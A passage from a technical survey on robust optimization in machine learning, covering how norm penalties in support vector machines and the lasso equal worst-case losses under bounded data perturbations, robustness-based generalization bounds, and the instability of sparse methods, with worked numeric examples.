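$$(m-1)\Big(\frac{c\|b\|_*}{m}-1\Big),$$

which is positive because $m/\|b\|_*\le\rho<c$. The minimum therefore never lies where the worst-case loss and the penalized loss differ.

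The condition matters most for data with many features. If the inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as examples, the data are separable whatever their labels. The training data for a spam filter with 4,000 emails and a vocabulary of 200,000 words will often be separable for this reason. Later work removed the condition by letting the adversary disturb the distribution of the data instead of the sample.

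### Shared and per-example budgets compared

With a per-example budget $\delta$, the worst-case hinge loss is $\sum_i\max(0,\,1-m_i+\delta\|b\|_*)$. The budget raises an example's loss by the full $\delta\|b\|_*$ if the example is at or inside the margin ($m_i\le 1$), and by nothing if $m_i\ge 1+\delta\|b\|_*$. For the three-example data, with $c=0.5$ and $\delta=0.5$, the losses are as follows.

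| Weight | Hinge loss | Worst case, shared budget | Worst case, per-example budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.375 | 2.625 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| 0.667 | 1.667 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

At $b=0.5$, all three examples are at or inside the margin, so the per-example attack adds $0.75$ to the loss, three times the penalty. At $b=1$, the examples at $2$ and $-2$ stay outside the margin even when attacked, and the two attacks add the same loss. The best weight is $0.5$ both without an attack and under the shared budget, but $0.667$ under the per-example budget. The per-example attack favors a larger weight because it keeps the two correctly classified examples from falling inside the margin. A norm penalty never makes the weight larger than the unpenalized solution.

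Xu and colleagues object to per-example budgets because of the total movement they allow. The smallest per-example set that contains a shared budget of $c$ lets every example move by $c$, so the total movement can reach $nc$ and the effective penalty can be as large as $nc\|b\|_*$. They use this to explain experiments by Trafalis and Gilbert (2007), in which an ordinary norm-penalized classifier often did better than a per-example robust one when the noise was neutral. But a per-example budget of $c/n$ lies inside the shared budget of $c$ and is never more conservative. Which of the two is more conservative in practice depends on how large each must be to cover the actual noise.

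Researchers also disagree about whether a robust classifier should keep a separate penalty. Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification*, argue that a separate penalty counts robustness twice, so they minimize only the per-example worst-case hinge loss. They are right for a shared budget, because a norm penalty with coefficient $\lambda$ and a budget of $c$ combine into a single penalty $(\lambda+c)\|b\|_*$. They describe their formula as equivalent to the theorem of Xu and colleagues, but that theorem concerns a shared budget, and the per-example and shared-budget worst cases can differ, as the table shows.

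With a per-example budget, the penalty protects against something else. Suppose the adversary may move every input by $\delta$ and then distribute an additional total movement of $c$. Applying the theorem's argument to the already perturbed examples gives

$$\sum_i\max\big(0,\,1-m_i+\delta\|b\|_*\big)+c\|b\|_*,$$

as long as some example is at or inside the margin after the first move. A per-example robust classifier with a norm penalty is therefore protected against a small error everywhere plus a larger one that could fall on any example.

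Bertsimas and colleagues tested their version on 75 public data sets, and it improved on the unpenalized hinge loss on most of them. They also derived an empirical rule for predicting when robustness helps, which is mainly on data with many features and classes that are hard to separate. On the data sets that satisfied the rule, the average gain in test accuracy was 5.3% over the unpenalized hinge loss and 2.1% over the regularized support vector machine. The 2.1% gain suggests that the per-example loss can help in a way that the penalty does not, though it was measured only on the data sets that the rule selects.

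The version with both terms remains in use. Nguyen, Tran and Nguyen (2026), in *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines*, attribute it to Xu and colleagues, who presented it as an earlier approach they wanted to improve on. In its dual problem, each example has a multiplier $\alpha_i$ between $0$ and $C$. Let $v=\sum_i\alpha_iy_ix_i$, which would be the weight vector of an ordinary support vector machine with these multipliers, and let $s=\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i$, where $\rho_i$ is the noise radius of example $i$. The robust weight vector is $v$ shortened by $s$, or zero if $\|v\|\le s$. An example whose whole noise ball lies beyond the margin has $\alpha_i=0$. Nguyen and colleagues identify and discard many such examples before training finishes, which saves time without changing the solution.

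### The norm and its square

The theorem yields a penalty on the norm, but the standard support vector machine minimizes $\tfrac12\|b\|_2^2+C\sum_i\max(0,1-m_i)$. Xu and colleagues note that the two forms are equivalent after a change of coefficient, because the hinge loss and the norm are both convex. This is path equivalence. If $\hat b\ne0$ solves the standard problem, comparing the optimality conditions shows that it also solves the problem with the penalty $c\|b\|_2$ for

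$$c=\frac{\|\hat b\|_2}{C}.$$

The noise budget thus depends on the solution as well as on $C$. For the three-example data, $C=1$ gives the weight $0.5$, so the standard support vector machine is protected against noise with a shared budget of $0.5$. Every $C$ above $1/6$ gives this same weight, but the budget falls as $C$ grows. For $C$ below $1/6$, the standard weight is $3C$ and the budget is always $3$. At that budget, the penalty cancels the gain from a larger weight, so every weight from $0$ to $0.5$ is equally good. For budgets above $3$, the robust weight is zero, which the standard weight approaches only as $C$ goes to zero.

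### Setting the budget from what is known about the noise

Practitioners usually choose the penalty coefficient by cross-validation, which tests several values on held-out data. The equivalence lets them derive it instead from assumptions about the noise, as with the lasso's column bounds. Suppose that the errors in the inputs are random with a known distribution, and let $c^\star$ be the smallest number that their total size $\sum_i\|d_i\|$ stays below with probability $1-\eta$. Then with at least that probability, the hinge loss on the error-free inputs is at most the observed hinge loss plus $c^\star\|b\|_*$ for all weights simultaneously, including those chosen by training. This holds even when the data are separable. Minimizing this bound approximates a generally intractable *chance-constrained* problem, in which the designer minimizes a loss level that the classifier may exceed with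 probability at most $\eta$.

Suppose there are 100 examples, each with one feature and an independent Gaussian error of standard deviation $0.1$. The absolute errors sum to about $8$ on average and to more than $9$ in about 5% of cases, so $c^\star\approx9$. Per-example budgets that cover all 100 errors with 95% probability need a radius of about $0.35$, which allows a total movement of $35$. The shared budget is almost four times smaller here, which supports the argument of Xu and colleagues. It is still cautious, because random errors partly cancel. If every example stays inside the margin, the errors raise the total loss by more than $1.64|b|$ in only 5% of cases, whereas the penalty is $9|b|$.

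The designer may instead be unsure of the total noise $c$. In that case, the designer can put a prior on $c$ and minimize the worst-case loss averaged over that prior. For non-separable data, the worst-case loss is linear in $c$, so the average is the hinge loss plus $\bar c\,\|b\|_*$, where $\bar c$ is the expected value of $c$. If $c$ is equally likely to be $2$ or $6$, the penalty coefficient is $4$. Xu and colleagues argue that the robust interpretation makes this possible, since it is hard to imagine having a prior on a penalty coefficient. They suggest the method for training sets assembled from several sources with known noise levels.

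When nothing is known about the noise, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor propose splitting the training set in half and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other. The direction and size of the differences suggest a norm and a budget for the disturbances. They also treat the test data as a disturbed copy of the training data to prove that the classifier's error approaches the lowest possible as the sample grows.

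## 2009 to 2012: robustness as an explanation of generalization

A norm penalty often improves predictions even on test sets that contain no attack. Xu and colleagues explain this by treating the test set as a copy of the training set in which every example has moved a little. Suppose each test example can be paired with a different training example that has the same label, and the distances within the pairs add up to $D$. An adversary allowed to move the training examples by a total distance of $D$ could then turn the training set into the test set. Therefore, for every weight vector $b$, the total hinge loss on the test set is at most the total hinge loss on the training set plus $D\|b\|_2$.

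The last section's three training examples (positive at $2$ and $-1$, negative at $-2$) have a total hinge loss of $1.5$ at the weight $0.5$. A test set with positive examples at $1.8$ and $-0.9$ and a negative example at $-2.1$ has $D=0.4$, so its loss is at most $1.5+0.5\times 0.4=1.7$, and the actual loss is $1.55$. The bound requires no assumption about where the data came from, but it is useful only if the partners are close together.

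### Pairing test examples with training examples

To show that partners get close, Xu and colleagues assume that all examples come independently from one distribution and that the inputs lie in a bounded region. They fix a distance $c$ and pair a test example with an unused training example if the two have the same label and lie within $c$ of each other. They then divide the region into cubes of side $c/\sqrt p$, where $p$ is the number of features, with a separate set of cubes for each label. Each cube has diagonal $c$, so a training example and a test example in the same cube can always form a pair.

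Let $T$ be the number of cells, and draw $n$ training and $n$ test examples. In each cell, both counts get close to $n$ times the cell's probability. The Bretagnolle–Huber–Carol inequality bounds the total deviation of such counts, and it implies that the share $\gamma$ of test examples without a partner satisfies

$$\Pr(\gamma\ge t)\ \le\ 2^{T+1}e^{-nt^2/8}.$$

For fixed $c$, the number of cells is fixed and the right-hand side falls exponentially in $n$. The unpaired share therefore goes to zero with probability 1 for any distribution.

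A paired test example has a hinge loss at most $c\|b\|_2$ above its partner's, and an unpaired one adds at most one error. Because the hinge loss is at least 1 on every misclassified example, the error rate on the test set is at most

$$\gamma+c\|b\|_2+\frac1n\sum_i\max\big(0,\,1-y_i(x_i\cdot b)\big).$$

A support vector machine with a norm penalty minimizes the sum of the last two terms. The bound holds for all weights at once, including those chosen by training. It also covers separable data, because its derivation uses only the first step of the equivalence proof.

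To prove consistency, Xu and colleagues let $c$ go to zero as the sample grows. The trained weights have norm at most $1/c$, since zero weights achieve an objective of 1. The loss of an unpaired example can therefore grow like $1/c$, and $c$ has to fall slowly enough that $\gamma/c$ also goes to zero. If the kernel is rich enough to approximate every continuous function, the error then approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve. For a plain linear classifier, the same argument shows that the expected hinge loss converges to the smallest that any linear classifier can achieve.

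The convergence can be extremely slow. Xu and colleagues suggest a schedule that keeps $T$ at or below $n^{1/8}/\ln2-1$, which is at most seven cells for a million examples. With two features in the unit square and two labels, each label then has one cell, and $c$ is the diagonal of the whole square.

### The lasso and density estimation

For the lasso, Xu and colleagues replace the pairing with an estimate of the data's distribution. They divide the square-root lasso's objective by $\sqrt n$ and let the adversary disturb the outputs as well as the inputs. For every $b$,

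$$\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2}+c\|b\|_1+c\;=\;\sup_{\mu}\sqrt{\mathbb E_\mu\,(y-x\cdot b)^2},$$

where $\mu$ ranges over a set of probability distributions. Each distribution in the set starts from the sample, with probability $1/n$ on every example, and spreads each example's share over a box around it. The sizes of the boxes obey the column bounds of the robust problem. The penalized training loss is thus the largest expected loss over all these distributions.

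One of these distributions is a standard density estimate, which spreads each example evenly over a cube extending $c$ from it along each axis. This estimate converges to the true density if $c\to0$ and $nc^{p+1}\to\infty$. The loss under the estimate is at most the penalized training loss, and it differs from the loss under the true distribution by at most a constant times the distance between the two densities. Since the trained weights have a penalized loss no higher than that of the best linear model, their expected loss converges to that of the best linear model. This proof assumes that the weights stay bounded, and a second version removes the assumption by letting $c$ fall more slowly.

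Statisticians already knew that the lasso is consistent, and Xu and colleagues present only the method of proof as new. The method does not cover the lasso as statisticians usually tune it. In these units, the penalty Belloni and colleagues recommend shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so $nc^{p+1}$ does not grow with $n$, however many features there are.

### Algorithmic robustness

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, turned the cell argument into a bound for learning algorithms in general. Divide the set of all possible examples, with their outputs, into $K$ cells before seeing any data. An algorithm is $(K,\epsilon)$-robust if, for every training set, the trained model's loss on a training example differs by at most $\epsilon$ from its loss at any other point in the same cell. The value of $\epsilon$ may depend on the training set. If the loss always lies between $0$ and $M$,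 then with probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$|\text{expected loss}-\text{training loss}|\ \le\ \epsilon+M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln2+2\ln(1/\eta)}{n}}.$$

The proof splits the gap into two parts. The first is the difference in average loss between new and training examples within a cell, which is at most $\epsilon$. The second comes from the difference between the fraction of training examples in each cell and the cell's probability. The inequality used for the pairing argument bounds the sum of these differences by the square root.

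Both the lasso and the support vector machine satisfy the definition, because their penalties limit the weights. If the lasso minimizes the mean squared error plus $\lambda\|b\|_1$, comparison with zero weights gives $\|b\|_1\le Y/\lambda$, where $Y$ is the mean squared output. Changing every input and the output by at most $\gamma$ then changes the absolute error by at most

$$\epsilon=(Y/\lambda+1)\,\gamma,$$

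and $K$ is the number of cubes of side $\gamma$ needed to cover the inputs and outputs. For $Y=1$, $\lambda=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.1$, this gives $\epsilon=0.3$. A linear support vector machine that minimizes the mean hinge loss plus $\lambda\|b\|_2^2$ has $\|b\|_2\le1/\sqrt\lambda$, so $\epsilon=\gamma/\sqrt\lambda$ for cells of diameter $\gamma$. Here $K$ is twice the number of cells needed to cover the inputs, because there are two labels.

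The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features. The following table uses a grid of side $0.1$ on the unit cube, with two labels, a loss of at most 1, a million examples and $\eta=0.05$.

| Features | Cells $K$ | Square-root term |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 2,000,000 | 1.7 |
| 100 | $2\times10^{100}$ | $1.7\times10^{47}$ |

The loss never exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative with six or more features. With 100 features, two points in the same cube can be a distance of $1$ apart, so the cells are not small either. Even cutting each feature's range only in half would give $2.5\times10^{30}$ cells.

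Xu and Mannor (2012) acknowledge in the journal version, *Robustness and generalization*, that complexity bounds are much tighter than the robustness bound for the lasso and the support vector machine. Complexity bounds use the linearity of the models, and they grow only linearly with the dimension. The robustness bound uses only the fact that the loss changes slowly.

The bound is more useful in settings where the standard tools are hard to apply. Xu and Mannor extend it to examples drawn from a Markov chain, where each depends on the one before, and to the median and other quantiles of the loss. They also extend it to new examples that come from a different distribution. For a loss of at most 1, the bound then grows by the total absolute difference between the two distributions' cell probabilities, and moving probability within a cell adds nothing.

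The same argument shows that, for all models at once, the expected loss is at most the square-root term plus the average worst-case training loss when each example can move anywhere within its cell. Minimizing that average is adversarial training with the cells as uncertainty sets.

### Counting only the occupied cells

Xu and Mannor suspected that a partition adapted to the data could reduce the dependence on $K$, but left this open. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, recount that a paper in 2017 claimed to improve the underlying inequality. Other researchers refuted it in 2020 and proved that the factor $\sqrt K$ is unavoidable for the worst distribution. Kawaguchi and colleagues get around this result by counting the cells that contain training examples. If there are $k$ of them, the square-root term becomes

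$$\zeta\left((\sqrt2+1)\sqrt{\frac{k\ln(2K/\eta)}{n}}+\frac{2k\ln(2K/\eta)}{n}\right),$$

where $\zeta$ is the largest loss of the trained model at any point. The total number of cells now enters only through its logarithm. If the cell probabilities fall off exponentially when sorted by size, $k$ grows only like a power of $\ln n$ and does not depend on $K$.

For the 100-feature grid, $\ln(2K/\eta)$ is about $235$. If a million examples occupy only 50 cells and the largest loss is 1, the new term is about $0.28$ instead of $1.7\times10^{47}$. The new term falls below 1 only when the occupied cells hold more than about 2,200 examples each on average. If every example has its own cell, as when the data are spread evenly, the bound still gives no information. The new bound can also be weaker than the old one when all cells are occupied. With two features and 10,000 examples in all 200 cells,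 the old term is $0.17$ and the new one is $1.4$.

*Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) points out that the improvement does not affect $\epsilon$, which has to cover the worst cell. Under the 0-1 loss, a single training example whose cell straddles the decision boundary makes $\epsilon$ equal to 1. Xu and Mannor had partly addressed this with *pseudo-robustness*, a relaxed definition that exempts some training examples and adds $M$ times their fraction to the bound.

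### Sparse methods are not stable

Robustness compares the losses of one trained model at two nearby points, while stability, an older explanation of generalization, compares two models trained on nearly the same data. A method has a uniform stability bound of $\beta_n$ if removing any one example from any training set of size $n$ changes the loss at any point by at most $\beta_n$. For ridge regression, $\beta_n$ shrinks like $1/n$. Any rate faster than $1/\sqrt n$ gives strong bounds on the loss on new data.

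Xu and colleagues prove that for the lasso, $\beta_n$ does not shrink at all. They take any training set, add an exact copy of every feature, and let $b^\star$ be the lasso solution for the original features. They then add one example with output $0$, zeros in the original features and a vector $z$ in the copies. The lasso can put all of $b^\star$ on the original features and predict this example perfectly. If the example is removed from the training set, putting all of $b^\star$ on the copies is equally good, and the prediction for the example is then $z\cdot b^\star$. The error on it can therefore rise from zero to the largest error a lasso solution can make on a point with output $0$, however large the sample is.

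The proof relies on how the lasso breaks ties between solutions, but the result does not depend on ties. Suppose 100 training examples have the input $(1,\,1.0001)$ and the output $3$, and one more has the input $(0,1)$ and the output $0$. The lasso with $\lambda=200$ gives the weights $(1.99,\,0.01)$. Without the last example it gives $(0,\,2.00)$, so the prediction at $(0,1)$ changes from $0.01$ to $2.00$. For ridge regression with $\lambda=100$, the same prediction changes only from $0.99$ to $1.00$.

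Ridge regression divides the weight between two nearly identical features, and one example can shift that division only slightly. The lasso gives nearly all the weight to one of them, and one example can decide which. In a companion paper, Xu and colleagues extend this instability result to a general class of methods that encourage sparsity. They call it a no-free-lunch theorem because a designer cannot have both sparsity and stability.

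The lasso nevertheless generalizes. Uniform stability is a much stricter requirement than generalization because it depends on the worst input, however rare, rather than on the average loss. In the example, both lasso solutions predict $2.00$ at the input shared by the other 100 examples. They disagree only at inputs where the two features differ, which is true of one example in 101. The value of $\epsilon$ in the robustness bound depends on the sum of absolute weights, which is about $2$ for both solutions.

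A robustness argument can cover methods that a stability argument cannot. *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013) uses a robustness argument for algorithms that learn a distance between examples, including versions with sparsity-inducing penalties. It reuses most of Xu and Mannor's proofs with slight changes.

### Whether robustness is the reason

Xu and colleagues describe their consistency proof for the support vector machine as "establishing robustness as the reason regularized SVMs generalize well". The proof supports the weaker claim that robustness is sufficient. Steinwart had already proved consistency in 2005 using complexity and stability arguments, and the new proof replaces one of his four steps.

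The proof also does little to explain why a penalty helps at a realistic sample size. It lets the penalty go to zero, and with a fixed number of features, a linear classifier trained without a penalty converges to the same hinge loss. The finite-sample version gives no useful bound for more than a few features unless the data are concentrated in few cells, yet support vector machines work well on text with hundreds of thousands of word features. For linear models, the complexity explanation accounts for more of what happens in practice.

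Xu and Mannor make a stronger argument for the central role of robustness by proving that an algorithm generalizes if and only if it is *weakly robust*. An algorithm is weakly robust if, as the sample grows, its average loss on nearly all possible test sets approaches its training loss. This definition no longer requires the test set to be close to the training set in any geometric sense. To prove that generalization implies weak robustness, they collect the test sets on which the two losses are close. Weak robustness is therefore close to a restatement of generalization.

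Better evidence for the explanation comes from a case in which robustness fails. Xu and colleagues consider a kernel that equals 1 if two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. A support vector machine with this kernel can fit the training data almost perfectly, but it makes the same prediction for every input it has not seen, so its test error can stay at 50%. The norm penalty still protects against small disturbances in the kernel's feature space, but any two different inputs are $\sqrt2$ apart in that space, so the protection does not extend to small changes in the input. A penalty can produce generalization through robustness only if the kernel maps nearby inputs to nearby points in feature space.

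### Generalization is not resistance to attack

The bounds in this section concern the loss on new, unaltered examples. Bounding the loss under attack requires separate arguments, usually about the complexity of the attacked loss. In the consistency proof, the distance $c$ goes to zero while the weights $b$ may grow as large as $1/c$. An attacker who can move each new input within a fixed radius $\delta$ can therefore raise the hinge loss by up to $\delta\|b\|_2$, which may grow without limit even as the ordinary error approaches its minimum.

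An algorithm can also be perfectly robust in Xu and Mannor's sense and still be easy to attack. Majority voting divides the inputs into $K$ cells and predicts the more common training label in each. All points with the same label in the same cell have the same loss, so the algorithm is $(2K,0)$-robust. But if neighboring cells have different majority labels, an arbitrarily small change to an input near their border can reverse the prediction.

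## 2014 to 2018: exactly when robustness equals a penalty

For years, researchers proved the link between robustness and penalties one method at a time. The 2010 survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* lists ridge regression, the lasso and the support vector machine as separate results. Bertsimas and Copenhaver ask which combinations of loss and uncertainty set make the worst-case loss equal to the ordinary loss plus a penalty. They credit El Ghaoui and Lebret with the first such result, and a 2009 textbook by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski with the most comprehensive treatment before their own. Xu and colleagues had also extended the work beyond the lasso to other norms for the loss and the penalty.

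### One theorem for every norm penalty

Let the loss $g$ be a seminorm of the residual vector $r=y-Xb$. A seminorm has all the properties of a norm except that it may be zero for a nonzero vector. For example, the length of the residual vector computed on only some of the data points is a seminorm. The squared loss is not a seminorm, because doubling the residuals quadruples it. The hinge loss is not a seminorm either.

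Let $h$ be any norm of the weights. The induced norm of a noise matrix $\Delta$ compares the change it causes in the predictions with the size of the weights:

$$\|\Delta\|_{(h,g)}=\max_{x\ne0}\frac{g(\Delta x)}{h(x)}.$$

If the uncertainty set contains all matrices whose induced norm is at most $\lambda$, then for every $b$

$$\max_{\|\Delta\|_{(h,g)}\le\lambda} g\big(y-(X+\Delta)b\big)=g(r)+\lambda h(b).$$

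The triangle inequality gives $g(r-\Delta b)\le g(r)+g(\Delta b)$, and the definition of the induced norm gives $g(\Delta b)\le\lambda h(b)$. So the right-hand side is an upper bound. To reach it, choose a vector $v$ such that $v\cdot b=h(b)$ and $|v\cdot x|\le h(x)$ for every $x$. Such a vector has dual norm 1 and always exists. If $g(r)>0$, the adversary uses

$$\Delta^\star=-\frac{\lambda}{g(r)}\,r\,v^\top .$$

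This matrix has rank one, since its columns are all multiples of the residual. It belongs to the uncertainty set because $g(\Delta^\star x)=\lambda|v\cdot x|\le\lambda h(x)$. The new residual is $r\,(1+\lambda h(b)/g(r))$, and its loss is exactly $g(r)+\lambda h(b)$. If $g(r)=0$, any vector $u$ with $g(u)=1$ can replace $r/g(r)$.

If $g$ and $h$ are both the Euclidean norm, the induced norm is the largest singular value of $\Delta$, and the penalty is the unsquared ridge penalty. If $g$ is the Euclidean norm and $h$ is the sum of absolute weights, the induced norm is the length of the longest column, and the result is the square-root lasso. Lu states the path equivalence with the squared version for every penalty strength, but the equivalence requires a nonzero residual. Without the third example, the small data set allows an exact fit, and the square-root lasso with $c=0.5$ keeps the least-squares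 weights $(3,1)$. The lasso does not return these weights for any positive $\lambda$.

The elastic net combines both penalties. If the noise is a sum $\Delta+\Delta'$, where every column of $\Delta$ has length at most $\lambda$ and $\Delta'$ has Frobenius norm at most $\mu$, the worst-case loss is

$$\|r\|_2+\lambda\|b\|_1+\mu\|b\|_2 .$$

The usual elastic net minimizes $\|r\|_2^2+\lambda_1\|b\|_1+\lambda_2\|b\|_2^2$. A robust solution with nonzero weights and residual also solves this problem for

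$$\lambda_1=2\lambda\|r\|_2,\qquad \lambda_2=\mu\,\frac{\|r\|_2}{\|b\|_2}.$$

On the small data set, $\lambda=\mu=0.3$ gives weights of about $(1.36,\,0.11)$, and the elastic net gives the same weights when $\lambda_1\approx1.64$ and $\lambda_2\approx0.60$. Bertsimas and Copenhaver write the first noise bound as a limit on the largest entry of $\Delta$ instead of the length of its longest column. Their own analysis of entrywise noise shows that this limit does not produce the elastic net.

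The theorem also covers very different penalties, such as the norm $|b_1|+|b_1-b_2|$, which favors equal weights on two features. With Euclidean loss, this norm corresponds to noise columns $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ that satisfy $\|\delta_2\|_2 \le \lambda$ and $\|\delta_1+\delta_2\|_2 \le \lambda$. The norm of $\delta_1$ can therefore reach $2\lambda$, twice the limit for $\delta_2$, but only when $\delta_2$ cancels part of $\delta_1$.

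Every norm penalty provides robustness to some set of disturbances, so robustness alone does not distinguish the lasso from its competitors. This weakens Bertsimas and Copenhaver's 2014 claim that the lasso succeeds mainly because it is robust and not because it produces sparse weights. The claim would need evidence that real errors resemble noise with a separate bound on each column of the data matrix.

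### An upper bound that always holds

For an arbitrary uncertainty set $\mathcal U$, closed and bounded so that the maximum exists, define

$$\bar h(b)=\max_{\Delta\in\mathcal U}\,g(\Delta b).$$

This is the largest loss that the noise could cause on its own, if the model fitted the data perfectly. It is always a seminorm, and the triangle inequality gives

$$\max_{\Delta\in\mathcal U}g(r-\Delta b)\le g(r)+\bar h(b),$$

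with equality when $r=0$. If some fixed penalty does reproduce the worst-case loss for every residual and every weight vector, setting $r=0$ shows that it must be $\bar h$. There is only one candidate, and the remaining question is whether the adversary can always reach the bound.

For Euclidean loss, the length of the sum of two vectors equals the sum of their lengths only if the vectors point in the same direction. The adversary therefore reaches the bound only by changing the predictions by a vector of length $\bar h(b)$ in the direction of the residual. Since the residual can point anywhere, exact equivalence holds if and only if, for every $b$, a change of this length is available in every direction. The uncertainty set need not be a ball or even convex. For example, in the work of Bertsimas and colleagues on the trimmed lasso, the adversary may disturb at most $k$ columns, but each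 disturbed column can still point along any residual, so the penalty is exact.

### Comparing the shapes of two balls

Bertsimas and Copenhaver work out this condition for losses of the form $\|r\|_p=(\sum_i|r_i|^p)^{1/p}$, where $p$ is now the exponent of the loss, not the number of features. The loss is the sum of absolute errors when $p=1$, the Euclidean length of $r$ when $p=2$, and the largest absolute error when $p=\infty$.

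Suppose the adversary's limit applies to the $q$-norm of all the entries of $\Delta$:

$$\Big(\sum_{i,j}|\Delta_{ij}|^q\Big)^{1/q}\le\lambda .$$

By Hölder's inequality, the change in predictions $\Delta b$ then has a $q$-norm of at most $\lambda\|b\|_{q^*}$, where $\|\cdot\|_{q^*}$ is the dual of the $q$-norm. Conversely, for every change in the predictions within that limit, some rank-one $\Delta$ produces it. The adversary therefore adds a vector $u$ from a $q$-norm ball to the residual, and the loss is the $p$-norm of the result.

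The discrepancy factor is the largest $p$-norm of a vector with $n$ entries whose $q$-norm is 1:

$$\delta_n(p,q)=\begin{cases}n^{1/p-1/q}&\text{if }p\le q,\\ 1&\text{if }p>q.\end{cases}$$

It gives $\bar h(b)=\lambda\,\delta_n(p,q)\,\|b\|_{q^*}$. For $1<p<\infty$, the worst-case loss satisfies

$$\|r\|_p+\frac{\lambda}{\delta_n(q,p)}\|b\|_{q^*}\ \le\ \max_\Delta\|r-\Delta b\|_p\ \le\ \|r\|_p+\lambda\,\delta_n(p,q)\|b\|_{q^*}.$$

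The lower bound comes from an adversary who pushes along the residual as far as the $q$-norm ball allows. The two penalty coefficients differ by a factor of $n^{|1/p-1/q|}$. They are equal if $p=q$, and for $p=1$ and $p=\infty$ the upper bound is exact for every $q$. In all other cases with at least two examples and nonzero weights, the upper bound is strict for every residual outside a finite number of lines through the origin.

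The shapes of the balls explain these conditions. With two data points, Euclidean loss, and an adversary who may change each prediction by up to 1, the possible changes form a square whose corners are $\sqrt2$ from the center. For the residual $(2,2)$, one corner lies in the same direction as the residual, so the adversary can raise the loss by the full $\sqrt2$, from $2.83$ to $4.24$. For the residual $(4,0)$, every corner is at least 45 degrees away from the residual's direction. The best attack produces $(5,1)$, which raises the loss only from $4$ to $5.10$. If the possible changes formed a disk, the adversary could raise the loss by the same amount for any residual.

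With $p=1$, the directions need not match exactly. Absolute errors add up whenever each change has the same sign as its residual, and a square has a corner for every combination of signs. With $p=\infty$, the adversary only has to increase the largest residual, which it can do by changing a single prediction.

The same reasoning applies to several other limits on the noise. The third column of the table shows how far the predictions can move under each one.

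| Loss | Limit on the noise | Change in the predictions | Penalty $\bar h(b)$ | Exact equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any seminorm $g$ | Induced norm $\le\lambda$ | $g(\Delta b)\le\lambda h(b)$ | $\lambda h(b)$ | Always |
| $p$-norm | $q$-norm of the singular values $\le\lambda$ | $\lVert\Delta b\rVert_2\le\lambda\lVert b\rVert_2$ | $\lambda\,\delta_n(p,2)\lVert b\rVert_2$ | $p=1$, $2$ or $\infty$ |
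| $p$-norm | $q$-norm of all entries $\le\lambda$ | $\lVert\Delta b\rVert_q\le\lambda\lVert b\rVert_{q^*}$ | $\lambda\,\delta_n(p,q)\lVert b\rVert_{q^*}$ | $p=1$, $q$ or $\infty$ |
| $p$-norm | $\lVert\Delta x\rVert_s\le\lambda\lVert x\rVert_q$ for every $x$ | $\lVert\Delta b\rVert_s\le\lambda\lVert b\rVert_q$ | $\lambda\,\delta_n(p,s)\lVert b\rVert_q$ | $p=1$, $s$ or $\infty$ |
| $p$-norm | $q$-norm of each row $\le\lambda$ | $\lVert\Delta b\rVert_\infty\le\lambda\lVert b\rVert_{q^*}$ | $\lambda\,n^{1/p}\lVert b\rVert_{q^*}$ | $p=1$ or $\infty$ |

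The exponent $q$ makes no difference in the second row because the worst noise has rank one, and so has only one nonzero singular value. The last row limits the noise on each example separately. Least squares does not meet that row's condition, so adversarial training with squared loss is not equivalent to adding a penalty.

The sum of absolute errors gives an exact penalty in every row, provided the adversary can choose the sign of each change separately. If a miscalibrated instrument instead shifts all predictions by the same amount, and the residuals are $1$ and $-1$, a small shift increases one error by as much as it reduces the other. The sum of absolute errors stays the same although $\bar h$ is positive, so the penalty is not exact.

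### Noise bounded entry by entry

A natural assumption about data is that no entry of the input matrix is wrong by more than $\lambda$. With Euclidean loss, this is the third row of the table with $p=2$ and $q=\infty$, and the bounds are

$$\|r\|_2+\lambda\|b\|_1\ \le\ \max_\Delta\|r-\Delta b\|_2\ \le\ \|r\|_2+\sqrt n\,\lambda\|b\|_1 .$$

Both sides are square-root lasso objectives, but their coefficients differ by a factor of $\sqrt n$, which is $100$ for 10,000 examples. The upper bound corresponds to the lasso's usual limit on the length of each noise column, since a column whose entries are at most $\lambda$ in absolute value has length at most $\sqrt n\,\lambda$. Minimizing the upper bound protects against all noise within the entrywise limit, but also against noise outside it, such as noise that puts a column's whole allowed error on one example.

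The exact worst case is

$$\Big(\sum_i\big(|r_i|+\lambda\|b\|_1\big)^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

and for small $\lambda$ it is close to $\|r\|_2+\lambda\,\frac{\|r\|_1}{\|r\|_2}\,\|b\|_1$. The ratio $\|r\|_1/\|r\|_2$ is $1$ if a single example has all the error and $\sqrt n$ if all the errors are equally large. On the small data set with $\lambda=0.1$, the noise adds $1.16\,\lambda\|b\|_1$ to the loss at the weights $(3,1)$, where only the third example has an error. At $(2,0)$ all three examples have errors, and the noise adds $1.65\,\lambda\|b\|_1$, close to the maximum of $1.73$.

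On larger data sets the coefficient may vary much less than the bounds allow. If the residuals are roughly Gaussian, the ratio is about $0.8\sqrt n$ whatever their variance, so for 10,000 examples the effective penalty is near $80\lambda\|b\|_1$. The upper bound is then only slightly too large, while the lower bound is far too small. The coefficient still isn't $\lambda$, so, as Bertsimas and Copenhaver emphasize, the direct connection between the size of the noise and the strength of the penalty is lost.

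### Solution paths that meet only at zero

Even when the two objectives differ, the robust and penalized methods could produce the same set of solutions as their parameters vary. For the losses and noise limits in the table, they share at least one solution, because both set all the weights to zero once the noise or the penalty is large enough. Bertsimas and Copenhaver's argument that the two methods need not share any solution is therefore too strong in these cases.

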